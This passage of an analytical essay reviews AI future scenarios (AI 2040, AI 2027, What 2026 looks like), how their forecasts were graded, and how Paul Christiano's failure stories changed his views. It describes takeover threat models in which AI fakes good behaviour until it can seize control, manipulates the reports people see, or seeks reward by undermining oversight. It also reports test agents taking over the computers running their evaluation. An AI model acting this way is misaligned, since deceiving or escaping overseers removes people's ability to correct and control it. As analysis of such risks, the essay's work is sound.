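- **2033:** Americans begin to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year, which grows to $1.6 million by 2035 because AI makes the economy grow so fast.
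- **Mid-2030s:** Both countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and tight limits on outgoing data keep it inside the data centres, where huge numbers of copies work on alignment.
- **Around 2040:** People become confident that the systems are aligned and give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still make everyday policy. The move to superintelligence follows.

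Alexander writes that it starts so soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

The authors don't plan a much longer pause before the handover because they expect the deal to weaken. Arms control treaties have often lapsed, and improving chips and algorithms keep making dangerous AI easier to build in secret. The authors also assume that China will cheat as much as it can. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

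That last estimate is very sensitive to one number. In a follow-up post, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives the team's best guess that cutting computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion go 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A project with 1.5% of the computing power has had a 67-fold cut. If the same pattern holds that far, the slowdown is

6^(log₁₀ 67) ≈ 6^1.83 ≈ 26

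so a one-year explosion would take the secret project about 26 years. With 3.5 in place of 6, it would take about 10 years, roughly as long as the plan lasts. This rough calculation leaves out the published research and any stolen models, which would help the secret project.

Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the story, the countries quickly become confident that nobody can steal their AI models, and they resume training in January 2030. He says the date could slip without harming the plan, but it matters that the countries can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. The team is also especially unsure how to organise American regulation and government, which is further outside its expertise.

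Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the transition to advanced AI, has criticised the plan for piling up "dry tinder". Larsen explains that the plan adds a great deal of computing power while forbidding companies to use it for the most dangerous research, so if the deal broke down, someone could quickly switch all of it to that research. Larsen suggests limiting the chips more and the algorithms less, and thinks this would also be easier to enforce.

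The objection matters more because the authors think the deal could easily fail. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they estimate about a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year at a constant rate. He also reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. If that range covers only whether the two governments make the deal, multiplying it by the 52% chance that the deal stays in good order for ten years gives about a 2–8% chance of both. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

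### The assumption that leaders agree

Friedman mainly objects that the authors can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. Alexander acknowledges that the story makes the United States wise "by narrative fiat", while China and everyone else behave naturally and cheat when it benefits them. Semafor's *View* compares the story to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told the outlet that his goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into something compelling.

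A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement describes the assumption most precisely. The reader says the scenario seems to need American leaders to adopt the AI safety community's whole view of the problem by 2028. They would have to believe that superintelligence is coming, that companies and countries are racing towards it, and that the race makes AI policy inseparable from policy towards China. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and asks why the government doesn't just take over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and a takeover is easier to campaign on than a treaty.

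This is a serious gap, because the team wrote the scenario to find where its plan gets stuck, and American politics is one of the most likely places. Because the scenario settles American politics in advance, it tests whether China would sign and whether inspectors could catch cheating, but not whether an American president would ever propose the deal. In his 2021 story, Christiano also made people more competent than he expects them to be, but that story ends badly, so the generous assumption makes the failure more striking. In *AI 2040* a generous assumption helps produce the success, so readers should give that success less weight.

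One could reply that a recommendation has to assume somebody follows it, as a doctor describing a drug's effects assumes the patient takes it. That is fair for the first decision, but the American government has to keep deciding wisely for more than ten years, through several elections. Part of the paper's explanation is that trustworthy AI advisers will improve politics, a claim readers can question separately.

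Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for someone who accepts the technological one, and suggests that one absurd premise is enough to dismiss the whole scenario. Dismissing all of it goes too far, since inspectors could count chips whether or not the economy doubles every year. But other countries join the deal partly for a share of the new wealth, so much slower growth would give them less reason to stay.

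Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through any other existing proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and he wants people to write similarly detailed scenarios for rival plans. He lists an indefinite halt to frontier AI, strict domestic regulation before any treaty (similar to an idea in a critique by Ngo), a treaty limiting the number of chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Until somebody writes these scenarios, the comparison is uneven, because readers can find weak steps in Plan A but the other plans are too vague to check in the same way.

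## How have dated scenarios fared against events?

The treaty in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, so it can't be checked against events yet, but Kokotajlo's two earlier scenarios can. He published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, and 2026 is nearly over. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and twenty months of its story have now passed.

### *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had talked to a language model. In his story, companies train huge models on images and text, adjust them to be useful, and release chatbots amid great excitement in 2023. The excitement fades in 2024 because the products disappoint. In 2026, AI assistants become good enough for serious paid work and investors rush in, but world economic growth doesn't speed up.

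In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who didn't check the date might take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he had some reason to be generous, but he also listed three misses:

- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, and Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024.
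- AI reached a high human level at Diplomacy in late 2022, and he had expected this in 2025.
- He had expected a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't come.

The first two are errors of timing, as events moved faster than he expected. The third is worse. In the post, AI propaganda and censorship keep improving until rival political camps control separate parts of the internet. Language models did learn to write persuasive text, but this didn't affect politics as he expected. The blog Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

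His predictions for 2026 have held up fairly well. Companies now pay a great deal for AI assistants, and large effects on economic growth and employment haven't appeared. He expected useful assistants to grow out of the technology that mastered Diplomacy, but the best-selling ones write code. The real 2026 has also been stranger than the one he described, since AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

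Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story up to artificial general intelligence and beyond, but he said in the announcement of *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. So the post covers only years that a writer could predict much about by extending existing trends. He has said that *AI 2027* feels more speculative to him than the older post did when he wrote it, because its story follows ordinary trends for about two years and then turns into an intelligence explosion. He would consider it a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the older post had so far.

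### *AI 2027* and how its team grades it

Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that his team wrote the scenario because it knew of no good one that played events all the way through. In the story, OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at speeding up AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in early 2027. By March, OpenBrain has large numbers of AI programmers that are better than any human. By autumn, its best system also outdoes people at AI research and appears to be misaligned. The story then splits into two endings, and superintelligence arrives within months in both.

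The team uses the scenario to update its forecasts, and the AI Futures Project describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the forecast for later years correspondingly faster or slower.

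The third step requires judging whether events are following the scenario's course, which the arithmetic can't determine. If they aren't, the ratio of speeds has no meaning, because events would not reach the same outcome even at a slower pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo applied the method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means reality kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Overall, they put reality at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

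Accuracy varied widely by subject. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software faults, the team had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation did not reach $500 billion until October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company is worth that much in June.

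Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research and development, was well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its old estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. If each category counts equally, the result is 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the second method because they didn't want computing power to dominate, and because they are most unsure how capable a given amount of it will make AI. Their choice is easier to trust because it gives the lower figure.

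### From a pace to a date

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, so it runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace,

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation with the other averages shows how much the choice matters:

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
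|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. After adjusting for this, they estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Dividing by one number assumes that whatever slowed the first year will slow the takeoff in the same proportion. In the scenario, though, progress in the first two years comes from investment and existing trends, while the takeoff comes from AI systems improving their successors. A disappointing SWE-bench score is weak evidence about how strong that feedback will be.

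By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had added a note raising the pace to about 75%. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. Part of the change came from new data, but the team had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing those by August 2026 was reasonable, but they included one of the clearest misses, so leaving it out raises the average.

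The team also reports misses that have no multiplier. In the scenario, OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, while the real gap between leading American companies was more like 0 to 2 months. The gap matters to the plot because a company with rivals close behind has less room to slow down when it finds that its AI is misaligned. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese state brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this doesn't seem to have happened. By then, the scenario's leading company is also secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The team doubts that the real leading companies are that secure, since they aren't secure against their own AI agents.

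### Other people's grades

People outside the *AI 2027* team have graded its predictions from early on. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the predictions for August 2025 with events up to the end of September, and found that events were roughly one month behind the scenario. August was four months after publication, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 80% of the predicted pace. According to the post, these were the easiest predictions to verify.

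Someone in Hamburg with no connection to the team tracks 53 predictions from the scenario. The tracker lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. That share rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are excluded, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are excluded too. The score therefore depends mostly on how one treats the 13 "emerging" predictions, which have neither come true nor failed.

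The tracker's owner also noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true early, while predictions about capability were running late. The main example of an early one is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in early 2026. The tracker compares this to Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that appears in the scenario in early 2027, and so counts it as about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead compares it to a sentence in the late 2025 section, where Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. On that reading, the event came a few months late. Both comparisons are reasonable, so a grader has a lot of freedom in scoring a prediction written in prose.

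Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the timelines research published with *AI 2027*, so its review is not fully independent. They had been more cautious than the *AI 2027* team and found the scenario far-fetched at the time. A year later, FutureSearch's reviewer called many of its predictions "scarily close" to reality. In the scenario, the American defence department contracts directly with the leading AI company, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In the scenario's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on how the government could use its models. Courts have since disagreed about whether such designations are lawful.

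The second match is loose. In the scenario, a company removes individuals it suspects of disloyalty, while in reality a government punished a company over contract terms. The reviewer says that it is hard to measure a story's accuracy, and reports China's absence as a clear difference. The review led FutureSearch to move its median forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031, a small change given how many events appeared to match.

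Second Thoughts made the sharpest criticism of the 65% figure. It pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the team had predicted, and that the figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. It granted that revenue stood at 80% of the prediction, and a member of the team replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which the plot depends on.

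### What a good grade supports

A reader who finds the first twenty months accurate may be tempted to believe the rest. An invented example shows how far the evidence goes. Suppose a reader in 2025 considers three futures: AI progress continues and ends in takeover (20%), it continues and doesn't end in takeover (30%), or it stalls (50%). Then the next two years look much like the scenario. The reader thinks this had a 90% chance of happening in either of the first two futures and a 30% chance in the third. The new probabilities are

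- takeover: 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%
- progress without takeover: 0.27 / 0.60 = 45%
- stall: 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

The probability of takeover has risen by half, but only because a stall has become less likely. If progress continues, the probability of takeover is still two in five. Only an observation that is more likely in one of the first two futures than in the other would change that. Evidence about whether companies can detect a deceptive AI might do so, but the success of coding agents doesn't, because optimists expected it too.

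Some of the team's correct predictions also deserve little credit. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that the description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it, and they call it an easy prediction.

### Compared with other forecasters

A scenario looks fairly accurate next to other forecasts if events move at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader would have done quite well by taking their promises for the next six months to mean six to eighteen months.

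In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends.

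Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, with its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but his comparison has weaknesses. His overall figure for the scenario, 70–90%, comes from its own team, and the other forecasters answered different questions. Also, when nearly everybody guesses too low, whoever guessed highest will look good, even if they were just more inclined to expect fast progress. Still, *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast on some measures and too slow on others, so the team didn't just guess high every time.

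### The mathematics behind the dates

The scenario's dates relied partly on a separate model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Its main input was the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, such as 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of this model. The most important objection concerned the version in which growth is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

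5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whatever it was at the start. An AI that begins with 15-minute tasks reaches 10,000-minute tasks, about a month of work for a person, in 31 months. One that begins with 15-second tasks, sixty times shorter, takes 40 months, only nine months longer. With ordinary exponential growth, the gap would be about 30 months. The critic argued that this choice of curve nearly fixes the answer, so the data have little effect on it.

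One argument for such a curve is that an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so the real curve must bend upwards before that point. But the argument doesn't show when the curve would bend, and the data available in 2025 couldn't settle that.

The critic also found that the team had publicly shown a curve that its model hadn't produced. Lifland replied that he agreed with some of the criticisms and would change several parts of the model's description, though he still disagreed about method. The error in the graph affected the grading. In February 2026, METR's time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

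Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he published 2030 as his own to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026, before the latest evidence, he judged that 2030 looked more right. The critique therefore did more damage to the claim that mathematics supported the scenario's dates than to the story, since the team's forecasters were already adjusting the model's output by judgement.

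### Forecasts that moved both ways

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 while he was writing. Newspapers often overlooked the difference between mode and median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the cumulative chance doesn't reach half until then. A journalist who reports the mode one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

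In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, of substantial errors in several articles, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the complaint was that newspapers had exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing old modes with new medians. The team's timelines did get longer during 2025, and the new model it published on 31 December gave later dates.

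Since then, it has mostly forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The medians have moved like this:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
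| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its test suite, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Lowering that requirement was a judgement about the milestone, and it brought the date closer without any change in the measured trend.

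In August, the team called its forecasts "slightly shorter" and added two new methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming alone. The uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is

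5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it allows the doubling time to shrink as AI automates more of the work.

The result is sensitive to the starting uplift, and estimates of it vary widely. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, while a survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the simple estimate to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

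Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but the agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs to all three. The team admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier to take account of the *AI 2027* grading.

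Lifland's August forecast also shows why medians alone mislead. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% by October 2070.

### November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the team published a post whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its main reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

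In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated for their model that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They based this on METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up (2^0.8 is about 1.7). In *AI 2027*, progress reaches the same level five months later. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

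The figure surprised the team. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

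The team reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, even with no further speedup from AI. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic had reported gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The team also ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which had a median of February 2027. The model had given these runs a very low probability, so this method assumes that the model was right about how AI progress works and wrong only about which of its simulated futures is the real one. The team looked into why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

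The August and November figures can both be right because they measure different things. The August figure, 70–90% of the scenario's pace, averages many measures over the whole period. The November figure, five months ahead of schedule, covers only how much AI sped up AI progress at one company in one autumn. Uplift was the measure furthest behind in February, yet the closely related November figure is ahead. Either AI research changed very fast in those nine months, or at least one of these two estimates was badly wrong.

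Outsiders can't easily find out which. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

Critics also dispute what the report implies if it is right. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually say the step after that is the slow one, because AI needs data from other fields, and METR has no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts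 in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* curve. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his finding and METR's could both be correct.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the change of direction was right but late, because companies had been describing this speed-up for months.

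The team assumes in its forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and in the same post it urges companies to pause and governments to agree on limits. If they do, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that wouldn't show whether the forecast was right.

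## Have stories changed researchers' minds?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 because of a report on Anthropic, not a new scenario. Yet researchers who write stories about AI failure say they learn from writing them. There is fairly good evidence that stories have led researchers to notice things and redirect their work, but it is much harder to find a researcher whose estimate of the probability of disaster clearly changed because of a story.

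### What Kokotajlo noticed

In his interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo gave two examples of things he learned only by writing. One comes from *What 2026 looks like*, where he had written that large numbers of people would be talking to chatbots. Because he was going year by year, he had to write what happened next. He realised that people would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, and that companies would have to decide what the chatbots should answer. He guessed that companies would train them to give an approved answer and perhaps make them dull, and that customers would then demand more personality.

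The other comes from an unpublished scenario he wrote while he worked at OpenAI. In it, one company has started an intelligence explosion and its rivals are a couple of months behind. Kokotajlo realised that the rivals would now gain from raising alarms about safety and calling for regulation and transparency, since they were no longer in the lead.

Both insights are about how people will react to AI, which a writer has to work out when each year of the story follows from the one before. Neither is much evidence about whether AI systems will be misaligned, and Kokotajlo doesn't say that either changed his estimate of the risk. They could still be useful. For example, someone campaigning for regulation might look for allies among the companies that are falling behind, and expect to lose their support if those companies catch up.

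### Christiano's two endings of 2019

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not match the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He then described, in two parts, the kind of failure he thought more likely.

In the first part, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force that wants fewer complaints and a public that feels safe might start by policing better. Eventually it gets the same numbers by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers only make them believe their money affects the world. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Then the world becomes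 too complicated for people to do this unaided, and the systems that take over the job also pursue something easy to measure. Human reasoning gradually becomes uncompetitive, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because performing well is how it gets influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But developers change systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to fake one. If influence-seeking systems spread, they would behave well until people could no longer recover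 from many of them failing at once. This failure, the "bang" ending, would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new, so the post didn't report a change of mind, but responses to it led him to clarify what he meant. After a journalist summarised the post as a story about human irrelevance, a commenter objected that Christiano's wording hid the robot armies. Christiano agreed that "influence" was a poor word, since he had meant it to include control of the military. He also granted that the first part was misleading because it describes the last period in which people could have acted, which might seem very short to an onlooker.

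He still thought a badly chosen objective alone would probably not lead AI to kill people. Developers could train systems to take only actions whose predicted videos look acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. He thought inner alignment failures were the only reason to worry about AI killing everyone. In his median scenario, people would solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

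### From the whimper to a takeover

Christiano built the plot of his 2021 story around reports that still look fine after things have gone wrong. In the story, there is almost no inner alignment problem, yet the machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In a 2023 talk, he described two routes to AI takeover. In one, AI systems pursue reward, and disempowering people might be an effective way to get a lot of it. In the other, a system with some unrelated goal behaves well in training. In 2019, he had described training on what people can measure as leading only to a slow decline, but by 2023 he thought it could lead AI to seize power.

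This is the best candidate in Christiano's work for a belief that changed through stories. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* he had written that his views on alignment might well change as he thought concretely about stories. But he had already described an AI that controls what its sensors show instead of improving the world. When a commenter on the 2019 post quoted that description, Christiano replied that it described the problem and not the most likely outcome. So he gave more weight to an idea he already had. He also wrote that a wider community had shaped the 2021 story by gradually refining failure stories, so his own writing was not the only cause of the change.

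For some time, he continued to expect a mostly peaceful loss of control. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that by default people would not make much effort to resist, and that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out whom to hold accountable. He expected violence mainly if people were unhappy enough to push back. By the 2023 talk, he included a sudden failure of many systems at once in the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. He added that removing almost any single element from his account would still leave some risk.

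### The lectures of November 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three nights in November 2026. In the first lecture, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

Christiano has mainly changed his mind about where the danger starts. In 2019 he imagined AI spreading through the economy before anything terrible happened. Now he worries most that AI companies will automate their own research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2021 he told Filan that AI would probably take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human work obsolete.

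Christiano had already written in the 2019 post that, with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the stereotype he had rejected, and that much the same problems would then occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By 2026 he had moved to the fast-takeoff scenario, which he had mentioned but not developed. Mowshowitz writes that, except for the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

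Much of the story's explanation for AI failure is the same. Training still rewards systems for high scores, people still struggle to tell honest systems from ones that cheat carefully, and slowing down still has drawbacks. Those drawbacks have partly changed, though. In the 2019 story, states that slowed down fell behind economically and militarily. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Christiano worried that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, thieves might steal the system or the methods for building it.

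### What Christiano credits

Christiano attributed his greater alarm in September 2026 to the recent growth in what AI can do and the continued difficulty of alignment. He gave the same two reasons when the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board. He also wrote that it had long seemed possible in theory that training AI agents to get reward would lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggested this was more than theory. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

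By November Christiano had more evidence. He told Patel that his view of the likely pace had changed greatly over the previous two months because of how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and because of reporting by METR and Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. BetaKit reports that in the second lecture he called October's surge of mathematical results an alarming warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He also cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI systems had done under 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now did about 40%.

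He doesn't credit stories in any of these explanations, but he may have learned from them what to look out for. In the 2023 talk he said that if the problems he described were real, people would probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. He thought it very likely that AI systems would do something crazy, such as disabling a server, before they did anything as bad as taking over a country. In the first Hinton lecture he said that the field had seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad were to happen". To say that, he must already have had an idea of the order in which things would go wrong, because someone without one could have taken the same hacked computers for a security bug.

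### The probabilities

Christiano's estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. In an early interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failing to align AI made the future 10% worse, and added that he had made the number up. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the set of estimates he published in April 2023. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reports another figure, which Christiano gave on a podcast. His dates for advanced AI come from Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*.

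| Date | Event | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early interview | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI | 10% | AI Impacts |
| 2021 | The same | 10–20% | Filan |
| 2021 | AI makes most human work much faster, then takes over most jobs | 5–10% within 10 years, 25% within 20, 50% within 40 | Filan |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | *Graphical Representations* |
| April 2023 | AI takeover in which most humans die | 11% | *Graphical Representations* |
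| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by takeover or otherwise | 46% | *Graphical Representations* |
| 2023 | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | 10–20% | Al-Sibai |
| 2023 | Advanced AI, which the show notes don't define | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Patel |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Christiano |
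| November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About 50% | Christiano |
| November 2026 | Loss of control within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if nobody slows down | About one in three | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | About two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier | Infobae |

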